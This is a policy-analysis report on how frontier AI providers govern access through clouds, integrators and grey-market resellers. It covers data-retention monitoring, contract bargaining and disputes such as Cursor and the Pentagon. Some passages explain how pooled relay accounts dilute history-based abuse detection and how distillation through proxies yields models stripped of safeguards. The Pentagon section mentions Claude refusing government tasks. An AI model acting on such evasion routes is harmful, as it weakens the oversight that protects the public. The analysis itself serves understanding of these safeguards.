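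When the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity, and can use these to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can choose to share the content and appeal. (There is one legal exception. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as apparent child sexual abuse material, even under zero data retention, because it has to report them.)

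OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, but the companies disagreed about whether a provider had to hold the data itself to detect them. OpenAI announced its system as a preview that it was testing with early customers. It planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical paper in September, but it is unclear whether it kept to that schedule. The announcement doesn't explain how the system would work for OpenAI's models on Azure or Bedrock.

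### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, together with Fable 5.1. Complaints had continued even after the company said that it wouldn't impose a similar rule on its newest Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. An early version of the safeguards became available on 23 November. It works as follows:

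1. The customer's prompts and responses go into storage in its own cloud account for 30 days, encrypted with keys that the customer holds.
2. Automated software scans the stored data for patterns such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, or an AI agent going beyond what its user intended.
3. If the software finds something, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can then look up the conversations in its own storage.
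4. Anthropic also receives an alert, but can't open the data behind it.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes this as a reversal. That is a fair description of Anthropic's access to the data, but the headline overstates the change because someone must still store the traffic for 30 days, as Metz states explicitly in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

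Protecting customers' privacy reduces Anthropic's ability to investigate. Anthropic originally argued that attacks can spread over many accounts, but the new system keeps each company's data in that company's own storage. The software can presumably compare accounts within one bank, but not one bank's traffic with another's. To recognise that one group was attacking both banks, Anthropic would have to match their alerts without seeing the prompts.

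Anthropic may not be able to do even this for Bedrock. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the company would receive an alert. But Help Net Security reports that on Bedrock, and in the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the whole data flow stays in its environment. An alert without content may be allowed to leave that environment, but the two accounts don't make this clear.

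Turow also described "occasional 15-minute scans", which might mean that each scan lasts 15 minutes or that it covers 15 minutes of traffic. In September, Help Net Security noted that Anthropic hadn't said how far back the monitoring looks. If it looks back only a day, most of the 30 days of storage helps with investigations after an alert but not with finding the pattern.

The safeguard also depends on who responds. A bank whose log-in has been stolen has good reason to investigate, and its staff may recognise unusual work better than a reviewer at Anthropic would. But if the customer's own managers are behind the misuse, they are also the people who receive the full report. Anthropic reduces this risk by offering the system only to eligible organisations, and it can presumably still suspend an account based on an alert.

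Anthropic charges nothing for the safeguards, but customers pay their cloud company for storage. Customers also lose some features. For example, under the system, Anthropic refuses new jobs in its batch service, which processes large numbers of requests in the background.

### The exemptions

Because the safeguards weren't ready in September, Anthropic let eligible organisations use Fable with full zero data retention in the meantime. AWS says the arrangement covers internal use on its platform through 31 December 2026. Anthropic also lets some companies that build products on Claude extend zero data retention to their own eligible business customers, under terms agreed with each company.

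Nobody was storing these organisations' traffic to search for attacks spread over many sessions, although Anthropic had called such storage essential only weeks earlier. Classifiers still checked each request, and Anthropic could withdraw the exemption after misuse. Anthropic's ordinary zero-retention terms for Claude Code also allow it to keep a session for up to two years if it is flagged for a violation (*Zero data retention*). But these protections work only if a single request or session looks bad enough to flag.

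The number of exempt organisations isn't public. They are probably less likely than average to misuse Claude deliberately, since many are large, regulated companies. This offers less reassurance about stolen log-ins, because such companies are attractive targets. Customers outside the enterprise programme remained under the June rule, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

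### What stayed the same on every platform

For customers without an exemption, data from covered models was stored for the same minimum period on every platform, and automated systems checked it. Platforms differed in who held and reviewed the data. The table shows the arrangements as of late November 2026, with the standard rule in the middle columns and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in the last two.

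| Route | Who stores the data | Whose staff review flagged content | Who stores the data under the safeguards | Who runs the scans under the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | Anthropic | Anthropic | Customer | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Customer | Anthropic |
| Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Customer | AWS |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google, with terms that also require sharing for Fable 5 | Google | Customer | Google |
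| Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not yet available | Not yet available |

Under the safeguards, the customer's staff do the human review on every platform. This removes one difference between the platforms, but it replaces three groups of reviewers, at Anthropic, AWS and Google, with a separate group at each customer, so a bank and a small software company may judge the same alert quite differently.

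Anthropic was able to require 30-day retention on all three clouds, even though one of them probably accounted for a quarter or more of its sales. But on at least one of them, Anthropic did not keep the right to look at the stored data itself, either because it couldn't or because it chose not to.

### Why the rule changed

If pressure from the clouds caused the change, the concessions should have appeared mainly on their platforms. AWS would have gained from that, because a bank that wanted to use Fable privately would have had to buy it through Bedrock. The switch to aws_review fits this explanation, because it restored AWS's promise to its customers during the summer, while organisations that bought directly from Anthropic got nothing comparable until September.

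The safeguards fit it less well. Anthropic offered them to direct customers from the start, while Microsoft, one of the three clouds, was still waiting for them in late November. All three clouds had also begun selling Fable 5 under the strict rule. AWS published its announcement within minutes of Anthropic's, according to Farris, although the terms contradicted one of Bedrock's main selling points. Anthropic says the clouds helped design the safeguards, but there is no public evidence that any cloud threatened to stop selling its models.

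The evidence of pressure from end customers is much stronger. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic says it worked with more than 100 of them, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Many told the company that they understood why it stored data but couldn't use a model on those terms. They would have had to rewrite contracts and notify their own customers that another company was holding data, and some had rules about who may see legal papers or drug safety reports.

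The design closely addresses these complaints. Customers wanted to keep the data on infrastructure they already used and to have their own cleared staff review it, and Anthropic agreed to both. Wells Fargo's security chief said the bank got "exactly what we asked for". Anthropic also gave the temporary exemptions to organisations of this kind, not to every buyer on a particular cloud.

Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic or from customers it chose to quote, and a company about to sell shares would rather say that it listened to its customers than that a rival forced it to act. Anthropic hasn't published figures for lost sales. The complaints on Reddit and Microsoft's restriction on its staff are independent evidence that customers objected, but they don't show how much business Anthropic could have lost.

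OpenAI's announcement came 13 days before Anthropic's, but it can't have started Anthropic's work on the safeguards. Eight members of a security group for large financial institutions had by then spent months working on them with Anthropic, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic's head of the Americas, Kate Jensen, spoke of hundreds of hours of work with customers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

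It may have affected when Anthropic announced the safeguards and what it offered until they were ready. Anthropic announced them almost three months before customers could use even an early version. The temporary exemptions needed little new technology, so Anthropic could have granted them in June or July, but it granted them only after OpenAI had publicly promised to keep offering zero data retention. By then, customers who had only complained in June could point to a competitor's terms.

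The evidence suggests that end customers were the main cause of the retreat, and that OpenAI's terms made their objections harder for Anthropic to ignore. Pressure from a cloud provider plausibly explains only the earlier change on Bedrock, and even there AWS may have been passing on what its customers told it. The exact date of that change would help in assessing AWS's influence. If AWS introduced aws_review when Fable 5 returned in early July, it had secured the concession after less than a month, well before OpenAI's announcement and before Anthropic offered its direct customers anything similar.

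## Who can impose terms on whom

Anthropic got all three clouds to store traffic from its covered models for 30 days, but it did not get access to the Bedrock traffic that AWS stored. Each side's bargaining power depends largely on what each would lose if they stopped working together.

### What a break would cost the provider

A provider's strongest threat is to stop supplying an intermediary. A simple formula gives the yearly cost of carrying it out:

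loss = s × R × m × (1 − d) + C

- *s* is the intermediary's channel share.
- *R* is the provider's total revenue.
- *m* is the margin, meaning what the provider keeps of each dollar of sales after paying to serve the customer and paying the intermediary's fee.
- *d* is the part of the intermediary's sales that the provider keeps because customers follow it to another channel.
- *C* is the cost of any retaliation, for example if a cloud company charges the provider more for computing power.

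The value of *d* depends on who chose the model. If Anthropic left Bedrock, the Dutch insurer could buy Claude directly or through Google Cloud. It would need a new contract and a new security review, but its engineers know they want Claude, so they might well accept that. The claims handler who presses "summarise" in her software has no such choice. If Anthropic cut off the software company, it would switch to another model, and she might never notice. Coding tools probably fall in between, because many programmers pick their model by name.

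This example uses invented figures. A provider has revenue of $10 billion a year and a margin of 60%. 5% of its sales go through a coding tool and 30% through a cloud platform. Neither retaliates, so *C* is zero.

| Intermediary | Channel share | Sales | Customers who follow (*d*) | Provider's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tool | 5% | $500 million | 50% | $150 million |
| Cloud | 30% | $3 billion | 50% | $900 million |
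| Coding tool | 5% | $500 million | 10% | $270 million |
| Cloud | 30% | $3 billion | 90% | $180 million |

If half the customers follow the developer in both cases, leaving the cloud costs six times as much as leaving the tool, the same ratio as their shares. But leaving the cloud costs less if nearly all of its customers follow and very few of the tool's do. If *d*, the proportion who follow, is 10% for the tool, this happens once *d* for the cloud exceeds 85%.

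For Anthropic, uncertainty about *d* probably matters more than uncertainty about *s*. Its largest cloud carries between 16% and 48% of its sales (*s*), a threefold range. The fraction of those sales that Anthropic would lose (*d*) varies ninefold if it could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. No provider appears to have published an estimate of *d*.

A cloud customer who follows Anthropic to a direct account becomes worth more, because Anthropic no longer pays the cloud's fee, but the formula counts that customer as worth the same. At the upper estimate of that fee for 2026, Anthropic keeps about 50 cents of a dollar spent through a cloud and 85 cents of a dollar spent directly. If half of the cloud spending followed Anthropic to direct accounts, it would keep 42.5 cents for each dollar previously spent through the cloud, a loss of 7.5 cents rather than the 25 cents the formula gives. Anthropic's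 largest cloud carried between $2.6 billion and $7.8 billion of sales in the first half of 2026, so the loss for those six months would be roughly $0.2 billion to $0.6 billion. This assumes that Anthropic has the machines to serve the customers who follow.

Retaliation could easily cost more than that. Anthropic has committed to buying computing power from the same three clouds into the 2030s, and it says in its prospectus that moving its work to other suppliers would be "costly, time-consuming", as Hindustan Times reports. In the example, if the cloud's retaliation cost the provider $500 million, the price of leaving would rise from $180 million to $680 million. But the contracts presumably bind the clouds too, and a cloud that retaliated against Anthropic would be mistreating one of its largest customers.

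A cloud provider can also retaliate without breaking a contract. Anthropic warns investors that cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own AI models. Amazon's salespeople could recommend a different model to Bedrock customers, and Anthropic might have trouble proving that this was retaliation.

### What a break would cost the intermediary

When a provider leaves, each of the intermediary's customers can follow it, stay and accept a rival model, or stop buying. Call the part who stay and accept a rival *a*. If *P* is the intermediary's yearly profit from the provider's models, and a rival's model is equally profitable, the intermediary loses

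P × (1 − a)

plus any other business that departing customers take with them. A customer's spending can't both follow the provider and stay behind, so *a* and *d* add up to at most 100%. The more customers care about the model, the more the break hurts the intermediary and the less it hurts the provider.

Suppose both intermediaries in the example earn a profit of 20% on their sales of the provider's models.

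| Intermediary | Follow the provider | Accept a rival model | Stop buying | Provider's loss | Intermediary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tool, 5% share | 10% | 85% | 5% | $270 million | $15 million |
| Cloud, 30% share | 90% | 5% | 5% | $180 million | $570 million |

Under these assumptions, the small tool's maker can refuse a safety measure much more easily than the large cloud company can. If customers cared less about which model they got, the cloud company would be in the stronger position, and its size would make the model provider's loss very large.

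AWS's Bedrock sells many companies' models through one account, so customers can easily replace Claude with another model. AWS has probably become less dependent on Anthropic since OpenAI's models arrived on Bedrock in 2026. Selling through Google and Microsoft also makes Anthropic less dependent on AWS, because a customer who leaves Bedrock can buy Claude from another cloud that it already uses.

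A provider also has to decide whether a partner's safety lapse is bad enough to justify the loss from leaving. Suppose a cloud's refusal to run a classifier creates expected harm of $1 billion a year, of which the provider would bear only $100 million through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Leaving the partner in the example costs $180 million, so a provider that considers only its own finances would stay, even though society would be better off if it left. Some providers may give weight to harm to others, but their shareholders and lenders also have a say.

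A provider risks less by threatening to withhold a new model from an intermediary than by threatening to break with it completely, because the new model has no sales yet and the provider would lose only future growth. Under Anthropic's storage rule, for example, a cloud that rejected the rule would have gone without Fable 5 but continued to sell Opus 4.8 on the old terms. None of the three clouds rejected it. A provider therefore has the most power over an intermediary just before releasing a much better model, and less once the intermediary's customers have that model and the provider relies on the revenue.

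### Few intermediaries or many

Governments often make private companies responsible for stopping other people's misconduct, as when they require banks to turn away suspected money launderers. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) argued in *Gatekeepers* that this makes sense when ordinary penalties fail to deter the wrongdoers and the companies lack enough reason of their own to act. The companies must also be able to stop the misconduct reliably, whatever other options the wrongdoers have, and the law must be able to get them to do so at a reasonable cost.

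Cloud companies meet some of these conditions better than others. Ordinary penalties do little to deter a foreign state's hackers, so there is a case for stopping them at the point of sale. The condition about other options is harder to meet, because a hacker who loses access to Bedrock can try another cloud, an unauthorised reseller or an open model. Having fewer intermediaries removes some of those options.

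*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulators should enlist the companies that supply AI developers with computing power. Under its proposal, these companies would protect AI systems from theft, keep records, check what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. This looks practical partly because regulators would need to deal with only the handful of companies that supply most of the computing power.

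The proposal mainly concerns developers training new models, which takes so much computing power that a cloud company can notice it from the quantity alone. Misusing a finished model may take only a few dozen tokens. To catch that, the cloud company has to read prompts or have software do so, which raises the same objections that customers had to Anthropic's storage rule.

Still, much of the argument carries over to distribution, where one agreement with a cloud can cover a large part of a provider's traffic. Large intermediaries can also afford specialists. If a competent abuse team costs $5 million a year, it takes up 0.5% of sales at an intermediary that sells $1 billion of model access but half of sales at one that sells $10 million, so the smaller company probably won't have one.

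The main worry about large intermediaries is that one lapse reaches more people. Suppose every intermediary has a 2% chance of a serious lapse in a given year. One intermediary with 30% of a provider's traffic would expose 0.6% of the traffic on average (2% of 30%), and so would thirty independent intermediaries with 1% each. But the large intermediary has a 2% chance of exposing 30% of the traffic at once, while the chance that all thirty small ones lapse in the same year is practically zero.

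A determined attacker only has to find one intermediary with weak controls, however little traffic it handles. If each of thirty intermediaries has a 2% chance of a lapse during the year, the chance that at least one lapses is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, compared with 2% for the single large one. Small companies probably lapse more often than large ones, which would widen the gap. Having fewer intermediaries therefore protects better against a skilled attacker who tries several, while having more of them reduces the number of ordinary users affected when one filter fails.

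All of this assumes the intermediary is willing. A provider can give fifty small resellers the same standard contract and drop any that break it, losing perhaps half a percent of its sales each time. AWS can negotiate, and over the summer of 2026 it ended up as the only company reviewing Fable traffic on Bedrock. A large intermediary that agrees with a safety measure will probably apply it better than small ones would, but if it disagrees, the provider may have to compromise.

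There are few public examples of providers cutting off an intermediary or threatening to. Two involve coding tools that a competitor had bought or was reported to be buying.

### Windsurf

Windsurf sold a coding tool that let programmers choose among several companies' models. In June 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had wanted to pay for full capacity, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*, a news digest. Anthropic said it was prioritizing partnerships that would last.

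Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, was franker, saying that Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said. He also mentioned Anthropic's shortage of computing power.

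The shortage was probably real, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic singled out Windsurf. Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot all seemed to have direct access to the new Claude 4 models at launch, while Windsurf had none (The American Bazaar, 2025). Anthropic had also released its own coding tool, Claude Code, a few months earlier. The decision was about competition, and nobody at Anthropic appears to have said that Windsurf was unsafe.

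The formula suggests that taking capacity away from Windsurf cost Anthropic little. A provider with more demand than it can serve can sell that capacity to another customer, so it loses almost no margin. Windsurf's users could also keep using Claude Sonnet 4 inside the tool by entering the key to their own Anthropic account, in which case they would pay Anthropic directly.

Windsurf quickly found other companies that could supply the older Claude models, but not Claude 4. If Anthropic had been trying to stop dangerous use of Claude 3.7, it would largely have failed, because Windsurf kept offering that model through other suppliers. A provider can cut off an integrator completely only if every other company that sells its model cooperates.

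*Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* reports that OpenAI's $3 billion bid for Windsurf failed, and that Google and the coding company Cognition divided up the business. Anthropic had acted on reports of a purchase that didn't happen, so an integrator that depends on one provider has to worry about rumours as well as its contract.

### Cursor

In June 2026, SpaceX announced that it would buy the parent company of Cursor, another coding tool, for $60 billion in shares. Cursor had by then used OpenAI's models for nearly four years. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, the maker of Grok, which competes with OpenAI's models. The purchase closed on 14 August.

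Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end the contract, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says OpenAI couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. It points out that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. Cursor would keep access to existing models until November but would get no new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

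OpenAI presented this partly as a safety decision. It said that custom contracts with large partners help ensure "safety at scale", and that more capable models gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra. OpenAI withheld Astra but left the older models in place, which fits that explanation because Astra was the more dangerous product.

Other details fit a safety explanation less well. OpenAI gave the longest notice its contract provided for, 76 days, which would be a strange choice if it thought SpaceX was likely to let people do serious harm with the models Cursor already had. The past violations it cited were breaches of contract, and its notice doesn't describe any dangerous use by Cursor's customers. OpenAI also stood to gain commercially. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the research firm IDC, argued that the decision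 turned access to models into a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

The motive seems best described as distrust of a competitor. Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI executive, said much the same: "It boils down to trust." Such distrust can be partly about safety, since a provider relies on an integrator to pass on its rules and report abuse. But the public evidence doesn't show that OpenAI would have cut off Cursor over safety if the buyer had been a company with no AI model of its own.

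The notice was a fairly weak threat. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Truell had an interest in playing down the damage, but if the figure is roughly right, Cursor could have lost OpenAI's models and kept nearly all its business. How much OpenAI depended on Cursor is unclear, because Cursor's share of OpenAI's sales isn't public.

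Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor by entering their own OpenAI key or going through Azure or Bedrock, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. With their own key, they would have become OpenAI's direct customers, and OpenAI would have known more about who they were. OpenAI would have earned nothing from programmers who moved to Azure, because Microsoft no longer pays it for those sales. Either way, software owned by SpaceX would still have handled and displayed the model's responses, so the shutoff would have addressed only part of OpenAI's stated worry.

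On 12 November, OpenAI announced that it was temporarily extending Cursor's access instead of cutting it off, but gave no end date, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build on 30 November. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement under which Grok Build would keep OpenAI's models and also get the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026).

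OpenAI says that in return, the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The mention of outputs suggests that OpenAI was worried about SpaceX training Grok on them. That would be mainly a commercial concern, though such training can also pass on abilities without the original safeguards. OpenAI also credited technical progress by the two companies' teams but didn't explain it.

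If the new protections are strict, OpenAI, as the provider, used the threat of a cut-off to impose terms on an integrator; if they are vague, it gave in. Neither company has published them, and as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* points out, it is impossible to tell what would prevent another dispute over the same rules. Clubic also relays TechCrunch's guesses about why OpenAI changed course: OpenAI wants more revenue before its share sale and may not want to abandon a popular coding tool, and SpaceX would like OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. Clubic stresses that nothing confirms this. If the guess about data centres is right, *C* in the formula would also have to cover computing power that the provider hopes to buy later.

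### The Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War began over safety limits, when the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses" and Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, publicly on 27 February 2026 and formally on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. President Trump also said in February that he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

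In this case, the customer was threatening to leave the provider, and an integrator, Palantir, connected the two. Palantir makes data-analysis software for armed forces and intelligence agencies. In November 2024, it announced with Anthropic and AWS that it would offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies inside its own software, running on AWS. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that the military had used Claude through Palantir in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

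Palantir's position resembled that of the company that makes the insurer's claims software. Palantir's users worked in its product, so Anthropic could apply its limits to them only through Palantir's contracts and Claude's refusals. Anthropic presumably saw little or nothing of what they did on classified systems, so it would probably have had to ask Palantir or the government whether anyone had crossed one of its two lines.

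The supply chain risk designation also put pressure on integrators. It allowed the government to forbid contractors, subcontractors and other suppliers to use Anthropic's products (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). A company like Palantir might be content with Anthropic's limits and still have to replace Claude to keep its government work. Losing the Pentagon's own purchases would probably cost Anthropic a small part of its revenue. The larger danger is losing other customers, because the government can restrict many of them through their contracts with it.

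That danger extends to companies with no government work. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or ask for extra contractual protection. The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, and by June it said it had moved most of its AI work to them. In the terms used above, *a* was high and the government could withstand the break.

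The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic had to win a separate case against each designation. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. At the end of September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on government supply chain security. Contractors who rely on Claude for government work therefore remain exposed to that designation, despite the California ruling.

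The appeals court's reasoning matters for safety measures in general. The government had argued that Anthropic could manipulate its models, but it dropped the claim that Anthropic could do this to Claude Gov, the government version, once deployed. The judges found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited occasions when Claude had apparently refused tasks the government wanted done, although Anthropic had since resolved them. Trained refusals and updates are two of the main ways a provider keeps some control over a model that someone else runs, and in this case they helped the government justify excluding the provider.

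An army that relies on a tool during a war has good reason to care whether the supplier can change it or disapproves of how the army uses it, so the government's argument has some basis. But most providers train their models to refuse some requests and can update them, so the same reasoning could apply to nearly any of them. Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties asked the court to reconsider, arguing that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

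Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Trump administration opposed this on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

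This is the only one of the three disputes in which a provider risked a large loss to keep limits on how people could use its model. Competition between providers played no obvious part in starting it, although Anthropic's rivals gained the business.

### No provider has cut off a major cloud

No frontier provider is publicly known to have stopped Amazon, Microsoft or Google from selling its models, for safety or any other reason. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every channel, including its own, in June 2026, but kept supplying the clouds with its other models. OpenAI's models were missing from Amazon's cloud for years, but only because OpenAI had promised Microsoft exclusivity.

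OpenAI probably couldn't cut off Microsoft, because Microsoft's licence lasts through 2032 and Microsoft runs the models itself. Unless the contract contains an undisclosed exception, OpenAI would have to persuade Microsoft to adopt a new safety measure or find a breach of the existing terms. Microsoft's channel share would make little difference, since OpenAI would have no lawful way to carry out a threat to cut it off.

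Anthropic's right to leave Bedrock is harder to assess because the full distribution contract isn't public. Anthropic hasn't broken with the clouds so far, but outsiders can't tell whether that is because it fears a break. The clouds may have accepted the storage rule partly because they expected to go without Fable 5 otherwise, which would have made a break unnecessary. It is equally possible that Anthropic never asks the clouds for anything it expects them to refuse.

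A gentler option is for the provider to make the service it runs itself more attractive than the one the cloud runs. Early access to new features already gives AWS customers a reason to choose Claude Platform on AWS over Bedrock. When a customer switches, AWS still makes a sale, and Anthropic runs the model and sees the traffic. Customers who chose Bedrock so that Anthropic wouldn't see their data are the least likely to switch.

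## Resellers the provider cannot see

Anthropic can negotiate with AWS because AWS is a known company with a contract and a lot of revenue to lose. Frontier models also reach users through sellers that have no agreement with the provider, including some the provider has never heard of. Most are presumably tiny next to Bedrock, but there is no reliable public figure for their total sales.

### From routers to stolen accounts

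Routers are the visible part of this market. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) puts OpenRouter's traffic at more than 100 trillion tokens a year, up from about 10 trillion, with over five million developers and more than 300 models. This traffic includes open models as well as frontier ones.

OpenRouter has accounts with its suppliers, so a provider knows whom to contact if something goes wrong. A second-tier reseller buys access from another reseller, which puts another company between the provider and the user. Qian, in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes traders who buy access wholesale and repackage it for individual customers on the shopping site Taobao.

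Those traders buy from relays, which are servers that take prompts from many customers and forward them through a pool of accounts. The provider sees the account holders, who may not be real people, but not the customers who write the prompts.

When an account is stolen, the provider attributes the thief's usage to the legitimate customer who owns it. If a thief sells access through the Dutch insurer's key, Anthropic's records list an insurer with a plausible address, and the insurer gets the bill.

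The table compares these routes. Much of it is inference from how the services work.

| Seller | Whom the provider sees | Can the provider link one user's sessions? | Does the buyer get the named model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router with an account in its own name | The router | Only if the router passes on a code for each user | The buyer relies on the router |
| Second-tier reseller | The first reseller | Only if both companies pass on codes | The buyer relies on both |
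| Relay with pooled accounts | Account holders, real or invented | Rarely, because users share accounts and may be moved between them | Often uncertain |
| Seller of a stolen account | The victim | It confuses the thief's sessions with the victim's | Uncertain |

If a relay forwards prompts to the real Claude, Anthropic's trained refusals and classifiers still work, but measures that rely on a user's history are less effective. When forty strangers share an account, a reviewer sees all their prompts mixed together and has trouble picking out anyone who is trying variations of a forbidden prompt. Banning the account cuts off all forty until the relay moves them to another one.

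### Regional bans

Most public evidence on relays concerns China, where Anthropic, citing national security, doesn't sell Claude. Since September 2025, its ban has also covered any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region, wherever it operates. To enforce the ban, Anthropic checks phone numbers, payment cards and billing addresses at sign-up. OpenAI also closes its API to China, Russia and Iran.

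Qian found relays selling access to Claude in China for as little as 10% of the official price, even though a ban should make it scarce and expensive there. Some sellers share flat-price subscriptions among many customers. Willison (2026) also lists free trials, stolen credit cards and other companies' unprotected support chatbots as sources of access. The share of the supply that comes from fraud is unknown. Some buyers may also be getting a cheaper model than the one they paid for, which would help explain the price.

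The best measurement of the market's size comes from the security firm Team Cymru. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the firm's researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and that the count later passed 80,000. They also saw connections from more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong to one group of 304 relays on US servers.

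The researchers couldn't read the prompts, so they don't know what people used the relays for. Seventeen relays sent Anthropic 58 times as much data as they received back, which could mean large-scale automated querying. It could equally be ordinary programming, because a coding tool typically resends the whole conversation with each request, often with long files attached, and gets a short answer.

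Qian argues that most buyers are developers, academics, students and hobbyists, and that American accounts of the market pay too much attention to a handful of AI laboratories. If she is right, the ban has moved many harmless users to relays, where Anthropic knows less about them. But lifting it would let Chinese laboratories buy openly, which is one of the things Anthropic wants to prevent. The ban may still make Claude less attractive to serious businesses, since a relay can disappear overnight.

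### Copying Claude's answers

A developer can train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from doing it with Claude.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without trying to copy the model.

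Anthropic says the companies bought access from commercial proxy services, which work like the relays described above. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which is harmless on its own. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, and accounts shared payment methods and timing.

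The copying matters for safety because the new model probably won't keep Claude's safeguards. If it is trained mainly on useful answers, its training data presumably contains few refusals to imitate. Anthropic also can't put classifiers on the copy, ban its users or withdraw it, and if the company that made it publishes the weights, no one else can either.

Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for restrictions on chip sales to China, so it stands to gain if its accusations are believed. The White House made similar accusations later, in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's embassy called them "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

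In September, three US agencies issued an advisory that named six Chinese companies and listed the American models each had allegedly copied. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of Chinese state direction. The agencies also drew on the AI industry's disclosures about proxy networks, so their advisory is only partly independent of Anthropic's account.

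Relays may offer a way to copy a model that is harder to detect. They can record every prompt and answer they handle, and Chinese developers have claimed that some relays sell these records as training data. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* says that systematic harvesting and sale remain unconfirmed. If it happens, a laboratory could buy Claude's answers to thousands of real programming questions without opening an account, and Anthropic would have no repetitive prompts to detect.

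### Which model is answering

A buyer who pays a relay for GPT-5 sees only text, and a cheaper model can produce plausible text too. Asking the model its name doesn't help, because the seller can instruct it to give any answer.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this into a statistical problem. A tester sends the same prompts many times to the seller and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers are compatible with having come from the same probability distribution.

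The tester measures how different the two sets of answers are, then repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random sets and measures again. If the difference between the original sets is larger than in 95% of the shuffles, the tester concludes that the seller is serving something else. The test can't show whether that is another model or the right model compressed to save money.

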